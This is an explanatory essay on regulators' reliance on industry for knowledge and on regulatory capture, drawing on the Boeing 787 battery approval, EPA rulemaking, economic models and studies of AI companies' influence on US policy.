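# Regulators' dependence on industry for expertise, data and staff

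## What overseers need to know and how the industry supplies it

Public bodies that regulate an industry usually depend on that industry for much of what they know about it. Firms run the tests, keep the failure records, help write the technical standards and employ most of the specialists, some of whom later join the regulator or work there on loan. This happens in banking, aviation, accounting, nuclear power, oil and artificial intelligence. Scholars of regulation disagree about how much harm this dependence does and whether governments can do anything about it. Here, an overseer is any public body that sets rules for an industry, supervises it or tests its products, with or without the legal power to block them.

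### One approval: the Boeing 787 battery

In September 2004 Boeing told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft, that it planned to install lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner. The FAA found that its battery rules did not cover several ways such batteries fail, so it wrote nine special conditions for the 787. One required a design that ruled out any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. Boeing then proposed tests and analyses, and FAA engineers had to decide whether these would prove that the battery met the conditions.

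Two of the batteries failed in January 2013, one on a parked aircraft in Boston and one on a flight in Japan. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed the approval. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), its report on the Boston incident, contains enough detail to work out most of what the FAA's engineers needed to know and who knew it.

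| What the FAA needed to know | Who held the knowledge |
|---|---|
| How the cells are made and what defects the process leaves in them | GS Yuasa, the Japanese maker of the battery |
| Whether a short circuit in one cell spreads to its neighbours | GS Yuasa, from a test in November 2006 |
| How often cells fail in service | GS Yuasa, from about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design |
| How the battery connects to the aircraft's electrical system | Boeing and its contractor Thales |
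| What a failed battery does to the aircraft | Boeing, in its safety assessment |
| How large lithium-ion batteries fail outside aviation | Researchers on US Department of Energy programmes |

In the 2006 test, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a charged battery. That cell vented smoke, and the neighbouring cells grew hotter but did not vent. Boeing concluded from this one test and the clean record of the industrial cells that a short circuit would stay inside a single cell. In January 2007 the FAA approved a certification plan that contained no test for an internal short circuit. Boeing later estimated in its safety assessment that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but the 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the two batteries vented.

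The nail test had limits. GS Yuasa used a preproduction battery, did not ground it as an aircraft would, and did not heat it to its maximum operating temperature. When the NTSB ran a similar test at that temperature in 2014, the failure spread to every cell. In another NTSB test, on a grounded battery at ordinary flight temperature, it did not spread. A single test could hardly have established whether a failure would spread, and an engineer would have needed to know a lot about batteries to see why.

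Car battery researchers outside Boeing's supply chain had that knowledge as early as 2000. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the FAA about the case, they had found that an internal short circuit could set off a runaway rise in temperature that could spread from cell to cell. The NTSB thought the FAA might have noticed the missing test if it had consulted them. FAA staff had instead "relied primarily on Boeing's expertise and knowledge" to define the tests. The NTSB still considered reliance on manufacturers a necessary part of certification that had historically worked, but it recommended adding a panel of independent experts when a technology is new.

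### What dependence does to an honest official

Boeing knows facts about its product that the FAA does not, which economists call an information asymmetry. Regulatory capture goes further, and occurs when an industry causes a lasting shift in its overseer's decisions away from the public interest and towards the industry. This definition follows *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), which applies the term to both making and enforcing rules. The book includes the quiet weakening of rules ("corrosive capture") as well as the older worry that established firms use regulation to keep out competitors.

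Information capture means capturing an overseer by controlling what it knows. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, originally used the term more narrowly, for burying an agency under more material than it can process. She argued that this can work even on officials determined to resist. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, also use the term for withholding facts and steering attention towards some problems and away from others.

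Bribes, industry money and the hope of a later job all give an official a motive to depart from the evidence. A bribe buys a decision, while industry money, such as a company's payment for a post inside government, gives the overseer a reason not to offend the payer. *Captured by financial institutions?* (Mosk, 2021), a paper written for European policymakers, gives the example of bank supervisors who might go easy on banks because they plan to work in the industry afterwards. Dependence on industry for knowledge can mislead even an official with no such motive, because it affects the evidence itself. An FAA engineer who opened the 787 file found a test in which the failure had not spread and a record of 14,000 cells without a failure. A careful and incorruptible person could reason from those two facts to the wrong answer, and a ban on gifts or on later jobs at Boeing would not have changed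 what was in the file.

### The four channels

Expert advice reaches overseers through meetings, consultations and committees. Mosk counted 240 lobby meetings disclosed between December 2019 and September 2020 by the EU commissioner responsible for most financial policy, his cabinet and the Commission's senior finance official. Financial firms and their trade associations accounted for 55% of the meetings, and consumer groups for 4%. Mosk points out that such counts cannot distinguish sharing useful expertise from trading favours. Both may happen in the same conversation. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials with experience of fighting cybercrime. According to the staffer, their testimony mixed helpful information with points that suited the company.

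Company data include test results, failure rates, accounts and safety assessments. The overseer can choose what to ask for, but the firm usually designs the test, sets its conditions and keeps the records. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa told the NTSB that they had run other nail tests on the battery, but investigators had no documentation of those tests to review. Under delegated certification, the firm's own employees also judge, on the regulator's behalf, whether a product complies. Boeing received approval for such an arrangement in 2009. Its authorised representatives and FAA engineers reviewed the 787 safety assessment, and nobody in either organisation caught the omission. Delegation drew far more public attention after two crashes of a later Boeing aircraft, the 737 MAX.

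Technical standards are detailed specifications, usually drafted by a private body, that say how a firm can meet a general legal duty. For example, a rule may require a battery to be safe, and the standard sets the test it must pass. In 2006 the FAA chartered an advisory committee to write a standard for rechargeable lithium-ion batteries on aircraft. Its members included the FAA, the armed forces, airlines and manufacturers, among them Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa. The standard was issued in 2008, and the FAA later accepted it as a means of complying with its special conditions. It includes abuse tests, but the NTSB found that it left out some features of how a battery is installed in an aircraft, a weakness it shared with the 2006 nail test. In a field too new to have formal standards, a company's own practice can serve as a substitute. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed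 feared that voluntary schemes, including the Responsible Scaling Policy that the AI developer Anthropic published in 2023, would set the agenda for regulation.

The last channel is staff. Overseers hire people from the firms, and some borrow them through secondment, a temporary posting from which the person is expected to return to the original employer. A secondee brings current knowledge of the industry but still has a career there to consider. Two safeguards are common when people move between the two sides. Recusal means that an official withdraws from a matter in which he or she has an interest. A cooling-off period bars a person who changed sides from working on matters touching the former employer for a set time. Under either safeguard, the official who must step aside may be the only one who understands the matter. This is a particular problem for AI safety institutes, the government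 bodies that test advanced AI models. Neither safeguard addresses cultural capture, a process Mosk describes in which officials come to share the industry's view of the world and take it for the public interest.

Wei and colleagues report that companies sometimes help pay for government posts for people with technical backgrounds. One interviewee remarked that more technical expertise in congressional offices makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Even where specialists clearly have this influence, it could come from bias or equally from their knowing which proposals would fail.

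### Why overseers end up dependent

Most of the relevant knowledge arises inside firms as they build their products. Only GS Yuasa, the battery maker, had watched thousands of its cells go through production. The FAA had not audited the factory before the fires because its Seattle office classed the battery as a redundant system, so the agency's automated process for choosing suppliers to evaluate did not select the company. Boeing relied on Thales, whose two audits found 11 discrepancies, none of them directly about how the cells or the battery were made. When NTSB investigators visited after the Boston fire, they found welding debris and wrinkled foil, either of which could lead to a short circuit.

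Firms also withhold a great deal of information, often for commercial reasons rather than to deceive a regulator. Even during an investigation, the NTSB never received the resolution settings of the scanner GS Yuasa used to check its finished cells. In AI, experts in nine of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in early 2024 named managing information as an important channel of influence. One example was OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

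Pay also draws specialists to industry, since firms can generally offer them more than a government salary. In a new field there may be few specialists to compete for. One expert in the AI interviews compared the AI industry with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when hardly anyone with credible knowledge was independent of the industry.

Timing also makes overseers depend on industry. Boeing applied for certification of the 787 in March 2003, the special conditions for its batteries took effect in November 2007, and the aircraft won approval in August 2011. In a process that long, manufacturers have to fix a design early, while research on the technology continues elsewhere. An overseer that writes its rules before a technology settles must rely on others to explain how it behaves, and the developer is usually the best informed.

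### Telling dependence from capture

Dependence on industry does not necessarily lead to capture. An overseer can rely on firms for nearly everything and still decide well, and one that knows its industry thoroughly may still serve it. Carpenter and Moss think that commentators diagnose capture far too readily. The commentators' favourite example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way as it aged. Later writers have repeatedly quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it proves only that one interested observer predicted it.

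Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted with intent to bring the shift about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The 787 battery case easily meets the first demand, because the FAA's special condition supplies the standard. It arguably meets the second for this one decision, since the approved tests fell short of what the condition required. It does not meet the third. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, a summary of the findings, attributes the incident to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA's failure to notice. Neither failure amounts to a campaign to bend the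 rules, although the NTSB does not investigate to assign blame and may not have looked for one.

The test's most contestable requirement is intent. Carpenter and Moss concede that it may cause them to miss real cases, but they accept that risk because they consider false accusations more common. Others, such as Shapiro in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, infer capture more readily from the circumstances. Shapiro thinks BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests a clear case because it was an abject failure of protection by an agency open to heavy industry influence. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible but unproven on the same facts. Their test also excludes some of what Wagner describes, because she holds that information can overwhelm an agency even when nobody is trying to manipulate the agency. The test is a sound guard against loose accusations, but a regulator that it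 does not classify as captured may still make systematically poor decisions because it relies on what firms tell it.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when regulation still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or entirely replaced. They suspect weak capture is fairly common and strong capture much rarer. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews did not think US AI policy had been captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry already had.

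There are three main views of this dependence. The first is that it leads to regulatory capture, whatever officials intend. The second is that it is necessary and governments can control it with safeguards. The third is that it can't be cured, so the judging should move outside government. Evidence can help answer some of the questions on which these views disagree, including whether company data mislead overseers who can't check them, whether staff from industry are more lenient towards it, whether standards drafted by industry are weaker, and whether overseers can build their own means of judging.

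## The case that supplied information captures the overseer

Some scholars think an industry can capture its overseer by supplying what it knows, without corrupting anyone. They describe four ways this can happen. Companies can send officials more material than they can absorb, or give them a free report that saves the cost of an investigation. In a complicated field, the industry may be the only party able to write a rule that works. Officials may also come to share the outlook of the people they deal with every day.

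### Flooding the record

Wagner's argument starts from how US agencies make most of their rules. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment on it, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues the final version. Appeal courts commonly limit the length of lawyers' briefs, but nothing limits the length, number or technical detail of comments on a rule. Wagner calls this lack of limits "filter failure".

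Court decisions encourage both companies and agencies to write more. An agency must answer only the significant comments, but judges can send a rule back if the agency ignores an important objection. A company that sues can generally raise only the objections it made in specific terms during the comment period, so the lawyers for a company that may want to sue put in every objection they can think of, with documents attached. The agency cannot know whether it will face strict or lenient judges, so it prepares for strict ones and writes a long defence of each choice. Congress asked for a "concise general statement" of each rule's basis and purpose, but Wagner found no case in which a court rejected a rule because the explanation was too long.

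Long records burden some participants more than others. A company cares about the few rules that affect its plants, and it already knows how those plants run. An environmental group has a stake in nearly all of the 300 or more rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues each year, and has to learn the technical details of each one from outside. As the record grows, the group needs more money to follow the rule and finds it harder to explain to donors why the rule matters. Many groups drop out, so the agency loses the people who would have told it which of the industry's points were weak or irrelevant. It is left facing a single well-informed party that can take it to court.

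Much of the bargaining happens before the agency publishes a proposed rule. If the final rule differs too much from the proposal, the agency may have to take comments again, so it tries to settle the details beforehand. It consults the people who know most and are most likely to sue, and it does not have to record those conversations. Bargaining can also resume after the final rule comes out. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, whose research Wagner draws on, found that litigants challenged 35% of the EPA's significant rules on hazardous waste and air pollution in court. They voluntarily dropped nearly half of those cases, which suggests that many ended in a private settlement.

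Wagner's main example is a rule from the mid-1990s on toxic emissions from chemical storage tanks at large petrochemical plants. The EPA required tightly sealed lids on most tanks and had an employee of the company look at each seal for leaks once a year. It could have demanded continuous monitors or regular checks with a gas detector instead. A company that found a leak had 45 days to repair it and could give itself two 30-day extensions. The company kept the inspection records on its own site.

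Twenty-two companies and industry associations commented on the storage tank provisions, along with two public-interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. The tanks were one part of a larger rule, in which the EPA addressed more than 100 disputed issues over 223 pages. The EPA did not explain anywhere in those pages why the inspections were so lenient, or mention that anyone had objected. Wagner surmises that the two public-interest groups could not keep up, and that the agency, working to a legal deadline, gave way where the industry could claim to know more. She also thinks the EPA may have offered lenient inspections in return for the industry's acceptance of other provisions. The record would look much the same, though, if EPA staff had thought that a yearly inspection was enough.

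With Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, Wagner also studied a larger set of rules, counting who took part when the EPA set limits on hazardous air pollutants. Before publishing each proposal, the EPA recorded an average of 153 meetings, letters and phone calls with industry, 9 with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. After the proposals were published, industry took part in every rule and sent more than 76% of the comments. Public-interest groups and state and local regulators together took part in fewer than half of the rules, and their comments averaged 5% of the total. These figures are preliminary and come from an unpublished 2009 manuscript, but Coglianese found a similar pattern in hazardous waste rules, with businesses taking part in 96% of them and national environmental groups in 44%.

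The counts show who took part but not why others stayed away. An environmental group with a small budget could not follow 300 rules a year even if every record were short. Wagner acknowledges that the participation studies do not identify the cause, and that nobody can separate the effects of excess information from those of shrinking agency budgets or political pressure. With Barnes and Peters, she found that the EPA changed its rules more when it received more comments. That fits her theory, but a badly drafted proposal would also attract more comments and need more changes.

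Another legal scholar, Steven Croley, doubts that information capture happens much. He argues that if one group gives an agency biased information, its opponents will have the chance to rebut it. Wagner agrees that this happens with prominent rules, the kind Croley studied, but her theory concerns obscure rules, which she argues are far more common. She and her colleagues searched 20 years of major newspapers and found references to only about 15% of 90 air-toxics standards. Opponents can rebut biased information only if they take part, and according to the 2009 figures, they were absent from more than half of the air-toxics rules.

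### Soft capture

Wagner's officials receive more information than they can handle. In *A theory of soft capture*, Agrell and Gautier (2010) consider the opposite case, a regulator that knows little and must pay to find out more. The firm it regulates offers it a free report. They use a mathematical model to work out when the regulator will accept that report and whether the government should mind.

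The model has three players: a government, a regulator and a firm. The firm's costs are either low or high, and only the firm knows which. The regulator can investigate, at a cost, and produce a report that is right more often than chance. The firm can produce a report of its own for free, but a less accurate one. The government can see whether the regulator has filed a report, but it can't tell who produced it or how accurate it is. Events then run in this order:

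1. The government offers the regulator a fee for filing a report, just large enough to cover an investigation.
2. The regulator investigates, or passes on the firm's report as its own.
3. The government reads the report and offers the firm a choice of contracts, each with a quantity to produce and a payment.

A numerical example, which Agrell and Gautier do not give, makes the incentives easier to see. Suppose the firm's cost is equally likely to be $4 million or $5 million per unit. The value of an extra unit to the government starts at $15 million and falls by $1 million with each unit. An investigation costs $0.1 million and identifies the firm's cost correctly four times in five. The firm's own report is correct two times in three.

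The government wants to pay a low-cost firm only $4 million per unit, but that firm could pretend to have high costs and take the contract meant for a high-cost firm, which pays $5 million per unit. To prevent this, the government has to leave the low-cost firm a profit of $1 million for every unit in the high-cost contract. A good report saves money because the government can make that contract smaller when the report indicates low costs. With the regulator's own report, the high-cost contract is for 6 units if the report indicates low costs and 9.75 if it indicates high costs. The firm's report is less accurate, so the government adjusts the contract less, to 8 units and 9.5 units.

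| Report the government relies on | Low-cost firm's expected profit | Regulator's gain | Government's expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.00m | $0 | $50.50m |
| The firm's, passed on by the regulator | $8.50m | $0.10m | $50.53m |
| The regulator's own | $6.75m | $0 | $50.96m |

If the regulator forwards the firm's report instead of investigating, it keeps the $0.1 million an investigation would have cost, and a low-cost firm makes $1.75 million more than it otherwise would. The two do not need to make a deal or even discuss it. Agrell and Gautier call this soft capture because it comes from a shared interest rather than an exchange of favours.

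In the model, the government understands all this but still may not stop it. It could pay the regulator more when later events suggest that the report was accurate. But the payment would have to be large enough to make investigating worthwhile when a free report is available, and to outweigh any bribe from a low-cost firm. With these numbers, the regulator's expected pay would have to rise to at least $0.6 million. The regulator's own report is worth only $0.56 million more to the government than no report, so the government is better off tolerating soft capture. It would pay for an investigation only if the regulator's report were accurate enough to justify the expense.

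The model also implies that free information from industry is a poor reason to cut a regulator's expert staff. The firm would make the most profit if the government had no report, and it supplies one only because the regulator might otherwise investigate. Agrell and Gautier add that a firm facing a more capable regulator will supply a more accurate report, even if the regulator never investigates.

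Agrell and Gautier see the same behaviour in Sweden, where the energy regulator oversaw 180 electricity distributors with very different networks. The government had asked the regulator for rules on service quality. In 2001 the regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme from the industry association, under which distributors compensated customers for power cuts. Parliament later pressed for independent rules, but the regulator's 2005 proposal drew on the structure and payment amounts of the industry scheme. The regulator saved itself a lot of work, as the model predicts, although the example does not establish that customers would have done better under rules written from scratch.

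The argument depends heavily on the regulator being able to produce a better report than the firm's if it paid for one. That was doubtful for the Boeing 787's batteries, because much of the best evidence came from the manufacturer. The model also leaves out officials who would investigate because they care about getting the answer right, and critics or rival firms who might tell the government something different.

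In Agrell and Gautier's model, the firm's report is only less accurate and errs equally often in either direction, although they describe the firm's information as biased. Real submissions can be skewed in one direction. When the US workplace safety agency limited exposure to vinyl chloride in 1974, it relied on an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost about $1 billion. Companies spent between $228 million and $278 million. A government that treated such an estimate as merely imprecise would lose more than in the model.

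### Rules that only the industry can write

An agency with unlimited money for investigations would still have to turn what it learned into a rule. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, who contributed to Carpenter and Moss's book on capture, argues that as a field becomes more complex, only the industry may have the expertise to draft rules that work. Officials can then accept the industry's terms or risk issuing a rule that fails.

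Some of the people Coglianese interviewed about hazardous waste rules described something close to this. One EPA official told him that the agency brought companies in as early as possible, because staff working alone from textbooks would write "rules that are ridiculous". A corporate official described leading an effort, over about nine months, to turn the company's own design and operating practices into a draft regulation. The 300-page draft, which included a preamble and a large amount of technical data, reached the EPA before the agency had really begun work. The official said that it had "a tremendous impact".

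A draft has this effect because the agency starts from it. One lawyer quoted by Wagner pointed out that whatever the agency leaves in a company's draft still reflects the company's thinking. To remove a clause, an official has to notice it, understand what it does and have something better to put in its place. Outsiders who first see the text at the comment stage have to do the same with less background.

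Both interviews are weaker evidence than they appear. The corporate official had reason to exaggerate the project's success, and the company's tested practices may have made a good regulation. Industry drafts can also spare an agency mistakes, as the EPA official clearly believed. McCarty's argument is most persuasive for fields that are complicated by nature, such as aircraft certification. In Wagner's account, the participants create some of the complexity themselves when they ask for exceptions and the agency adds text to protect itself in court. An agency might avoid that part of the problem by writing simpler rules.

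### Cultural capture

The legal scholar James Kwak identified three ways in which officials come to share an industry's outlook, and Wei and colleagues use them in their study of AI policy. Officials are more likely to accept a position from someone they see as a member of their own group, someone in their social network, or someone whose wealth, standing or intellect they admire. In Kwak's account, this can happen even when the position is correct and the person who holds it is sincere. For instance, an official who trained as an engineer might read another engineer's safety analysis more sympathetically than a complaint from a residents' group.

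Coglianese's interviews offer slight evidence of the second route, through relationships. One EPA official praised a trade association for doing anything the agency asked. The association had sued the EPA over a rule the official had helped write, but the official still said it was "literally a pleasure working with those people".

This sympathy does not seem to come mainly from hope of a job. Agrell and Gautier, summarising earlier research, report that empathy with regulated firms is common among junior and mid-level staff, although only a small fraction of them seek or find work in the industry. Wei and colleagues suggest remedies for most of the channels of influence they identify, but call only for more research on the cultural channels.

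Cultural capture is also the hardest of the four mechanisms to prove. An official who adopts the industry's view may have absorbed its assumptions or learned facts that would persuade anyone. An official who needs a trade association's data next year has a practical reason to stay on good terms with it. A friendly remark in an interview fits all of these explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to compare the decisions of officials who faced the same evidence but had different ties to the industry.

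### Evidence from AI policy

The 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 came from universities, government and civil society. Of 15 channels through which the AI industry might influence US policy, they most often named these four:

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering attention towards some problems and framing how officials see them | 15 |
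| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and testimony at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research agendas or promoting particular researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or choosing which ones to release | 9 |

Wei and colleagues list information overload, the channel closest to Wagner's argument, separately from these four. The experts worried less about overload than about AI companies deciding what officials discuss and how much they find out. That is understandable in a field where companies keep much of their knowledge to themselves. But the experts were outside the industry, and these were their early impressions of a policy area that had barely taken shape. The counts measure how many of them shared a concern, not how much influence companies had.

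In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined comments that companies and others sent to 40 federal dockets on AI. A docket is the public file an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones and copies from mass campaigns. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

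A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from universities cited 2.4 times as many, those from civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited roughly eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to their trade associations.

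Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference in how often businesses and other commenters cited their own work, although they had expected businesses to do so more, as earlier researchers had found in public health. Just 38 commenters, including companies, trade associations, civil society groups and universities, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

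This is good evidence against a crude version of Wagner's theory, in which companies overwhelm an agency with studies and references. It does not test her own theory, which concerns the volume of material, because a comparison at equal length removes differences in volume. Tran and colleagues also left out every attachment after the first. Citations are also an imperfect measure of information. A company can fill 50 pages with details of its own systems and costs without citing anything, and outsiders would find those details the hardest to check.

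Wagner expects information capture in obscure technical rules that few people follow, but the AI dockets drew an average of more than 300 comments each. Many of these dockets have also not led to any regulation. A company answering a general request for information has less need to list every possible objection, because there may never be a rule to challenge in court.

Tran and colleagues also did not measure whether comments changed anything, and the earlier research they review is divided. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they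 do this to protect themselves in court while keeping control of policy. If he is right, the duty to answer comments takes up a lot of agencies' time but forces fewer concessions than Wagner fears.

The AI data don't include private contacts. In the air-toxics study, the gap between industry and public-interest groups was widest in contacts made before the public saw a proposal. AI policy could have a similar gap that doesn't show up in the comments, and researchers would need agencies' records of meetings and calls to find it.

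## The case that reliance on industry is necessary and can be disciplined

Other scholars agree that companies can mislead regulators, but think regulators would do worse if they learned nothing from companies. They focus on how to get accurate information, including facts that companies would rather not share. They suggest exploiting differences between companies, building long relationships with them, giving their experts a formal role in drafting rules, and starting from a rule the industry dislikes so that companies have to argue against it with evidence.

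### What agencies cannot find out alone

Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) write in *Seeking Truth for Power* that before an agency can write a sensible rule, it needs to know how serious a problem is, what causes it, what could be done about it and what each remedy would cost. After a series of blowouts in Firestone tyres, for example, the US road safety regulator had to work out how far heat, underinflation, the tyres and the vehicles each contributed. Independent researchers can often supply the general science, such as a pollutant's effect on health. They are less likely to know how a particular factory runs or how long a new design takes to reach production, which companies learn in the ordinary course of business.

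An agency can try to reproduce this knowledge, but that is slow and may fail. In the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to show that tobacco companies were adding nicotine to cigarettes. Its laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and found nothing useful. The FDA learned more from an industry informant, who confirmed that companies could make tobacco without nicotine, and from patent applications in which the companies boasted of their methods for controlling nicotine levels.

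Legal powers to demand information only partly solve the problem. Officials must already know enough to ask the right question, companies seldom volunteer more than the question covers, and an incomplete answer is hard to tell from a complete one. US law requires chemical companies to give the EPA their studies of toxic substances. When the EPA offered a five-year amnesty to companies that had failed to do so, they handed over 11,000 old studies that the EPA had not had when regulating chemicals. Some companies said the reporting rules had been unclear.

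An agency that can refuse to approve a product has more leverage, but the company then has a motive to report only favorable information. Eli Lilly did not tell the FDA about overseas deaths associated with its drug Oraflex. The drug had reportedly caused about 50 deaths in the United States by the time the company pleaded guilty and withdrew it.

### How an industry's silence breaks

Coglianese and colleagues treat the problem as a game between companies. All the companies benefit if none of them reveals a hazard, but one may be enough to inform the regulator. They illustrate this with two firms and invented payoffs, where a higher number is better for the firm.

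| What the firms do | Payoffs when the firms are alike (A, B) | Payoffs when B can gain by talking (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only A talks | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Only B talks | 0, 8 | 0, 11 |
| Both talk | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |

When the firms are alike, both do best if neither talks. But a firm that stays silent while the other talks gets nothing, so with these payoffs, a firm should talk if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the other will.

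When B can gain by talking, it does better by talking than by staying silent, whatever A does. A expects this, so it talks too and gets 4 instead of 0. Both firms end up worse off than if they had stayed silent, and the regulator learns what it needs to know.

A regulator can therefore look for a company in B's position. In the 1970s, makers of aerosol sprays tried to unite against a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, propellants that damage the ozone layer. But S.C. Johnson announced that it would stop using them, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. It had developed water-based propellants 20 years earlier and used chlorofluorocarbons in only a small fraction of its aerosols, so a ban would hurt its competitors more. A rule that adds $10 to each unit's cost can even help a company if it adds $20 to its competitors' costs.

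If no such company exists, the regulator can try to create one. If B's payoff for talking alone had been 9, a reward worth 2 would have been enough to change its mind. The reward might be lighter enforcement, public recognition, better access to officials, or a standard that requires a technology the company already uses. That last reward comes close to the older kind of capture, in which a firm uses regulation against its competitors. Coglianese and colleagues accept this risk and argue that some capture by individual firms may serve the public if the agency gets information that leads to better rules.

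### How openness can cost information

A company that cooperates with regulators may face retaliation from others in its industry. A former vice president of a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that after his company cooperated, competitors insulted it, withheld support on unrelated legislation, and occasionally tried to delay its new construction. An employee who talks to a regulator can lose their job and struggle to find another in the industry.

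Some of the laws meant to prevent capture discourage companies from giving regulators information. A US federal advisory committee must include competing interests and meet in public, so competitors can see who revealed what. Coglianese and colleagues doubt that the FDA would have learned much about cigarettes from tobacco companies on such a committee. They think that officials get their most valuable information by telephone or in the corridor outside the meeting, and that the law should leave room for some private contact. They accept that companies will use private meetings to push for favourable rules, as critics fear, but argue that companies will do this in any setting and will reveal damaging facts only in private.

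That reply doesn't address the risk that a company's misleading estimate will go unchallenged in private, when a rival or an environmental group could have challenged it in public. The EPA's private contacts before its air-toxics proposals were overwhelmingly with industry, and nobody outside those conversations can tell how many revealed something damaging and how many were ordinary lobbying. Coglianese and colleagues cite a study by William West of 16 proposed rules that agencies changed before issuing them. New facts from public comments substantially influenced only one, while informal political processes changed 14. This supports their low opinion of formal comments, but it also suggests that private contact changes rules for reasons other than better information.

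An agency can use two checks on what companies tell it. One is to consult several sources and consider what each has to gain. If most companies say that a rule will be ruinously expensive and a similar company says that it will be cheap, the agency should give more weight to the second estimate, because it goes against that company's apparent interest. A low estimate from a consumer group deserves less weight, since the group wants the rule. The other check is to maintain a long relationship with a company, so that the agency can retaliate later if it catches the company misleading it. Both checks depend on the agency knowing enough to notice a problem. David Kessler, who led the FDA's tobacco investigation, recalled that when a company answered his staff's questions, they "had no way to challenge" what it said.

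### Close ties that work

Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, objects to calling a close relationship between a regulator and an industry "capture", because the word implies the relationship is bad before anyone has looked at its results. Other scholars praise much the same closeness as "collaboration", and she thinks the two differ in degree or in outcome. Such relationships can include borrowed staff, as at the UK Takeover Panel, which regulates company takeovers. Her most detailed example is the reporting of safety problems in aviation.

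Since 1975 the FAA has promised not to penalise airlines and their employees when they report safety problems. It made agreements with 73 airlines between 1990 and 2009. In 2001 it also promised not to release the reports under freedom of information law, the kind of secrecy that Coglianese and colleagues recommend. An independent scholar put the total at about 900,000 reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, thought this information could not be obtained any other way. Fatal accidents are now much rarer than in the 1960s, but Reiss does not claim that the reports caused the improvement, because many other things changed too.

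The FAA's relationship with Southwest Airlines went badly wrong. In 2007 many of the airline's aircraft turned out to be in breach of a safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently raised the problem in 2003, but the official who oversaw the airline's maintenance was close to its senior managers. FAA staff let the aircraft keep flying and warned Southwest about upcoming inspections.

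These cases differ in the airline's incentives as well as in the closeness of the relationship. The reporting programme's written terms generally excluded criminal behaviour and problems that an airline disclosed only because it expected an inspection. An airline therefore had a reason to report a problem before the FAA found it. At Southwest, advance warnings weakened that incentive because the airline could prepare for the inspectors. The comparison suggests that leniency is safer when it follows a public rule and the regulator still carries out real inspections.

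Thaw (2014), in *Enlightened Regulatory Capture*, goes a step further, to a case in which private experts helped to write the rule itself. A 1996 law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, led to national rules for protecting electronic health data. Before the formal rulemaking began, a committee of representatives from interested organisations worked out what the rules should require. According to Thaw, its members used their expertise to produce strong rules, even though these would cost their own organisations more. He attributes this to three conditions:

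- The law required the government to adopt the recommendations of a committee that combined private interests with less partisan specialists.
- The committee had looser procedures than usual, which made it harder for one group to take control from within.
- Members had reasons to take part other than advancing their employers' interests.

He contrasts this with negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency and the affected parties try to agree on a draft. This process has a mixed record, and one weakness is that a party can get its way by threatening to delay it or make it collapse.

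This is thin evidence for a general method. Thaw knows of no other case like it and thinks Congress may have created the arrangement by accident. With only one success, it is hard to tell which of the conditions mattered. Accepting higher costs does not prove that an organisation is public-spirited, because one with good security could gain from a rule that cost its competitors even more. And because the government must adopt the committee's advice, the agency could not refuse a weak rule if all the industry members wanted one and the specialists could not outweigh them.

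### Starting from a rule the industry dislikes

Most proposals for preventing capture try to reduce the industry's influence. Tai, in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues that reducing influence also reduces the supply of information, because companies pay for research partly in the hope of changing a rule. Tai would let them keep their influence but make the initial rule stricter than the public needs.

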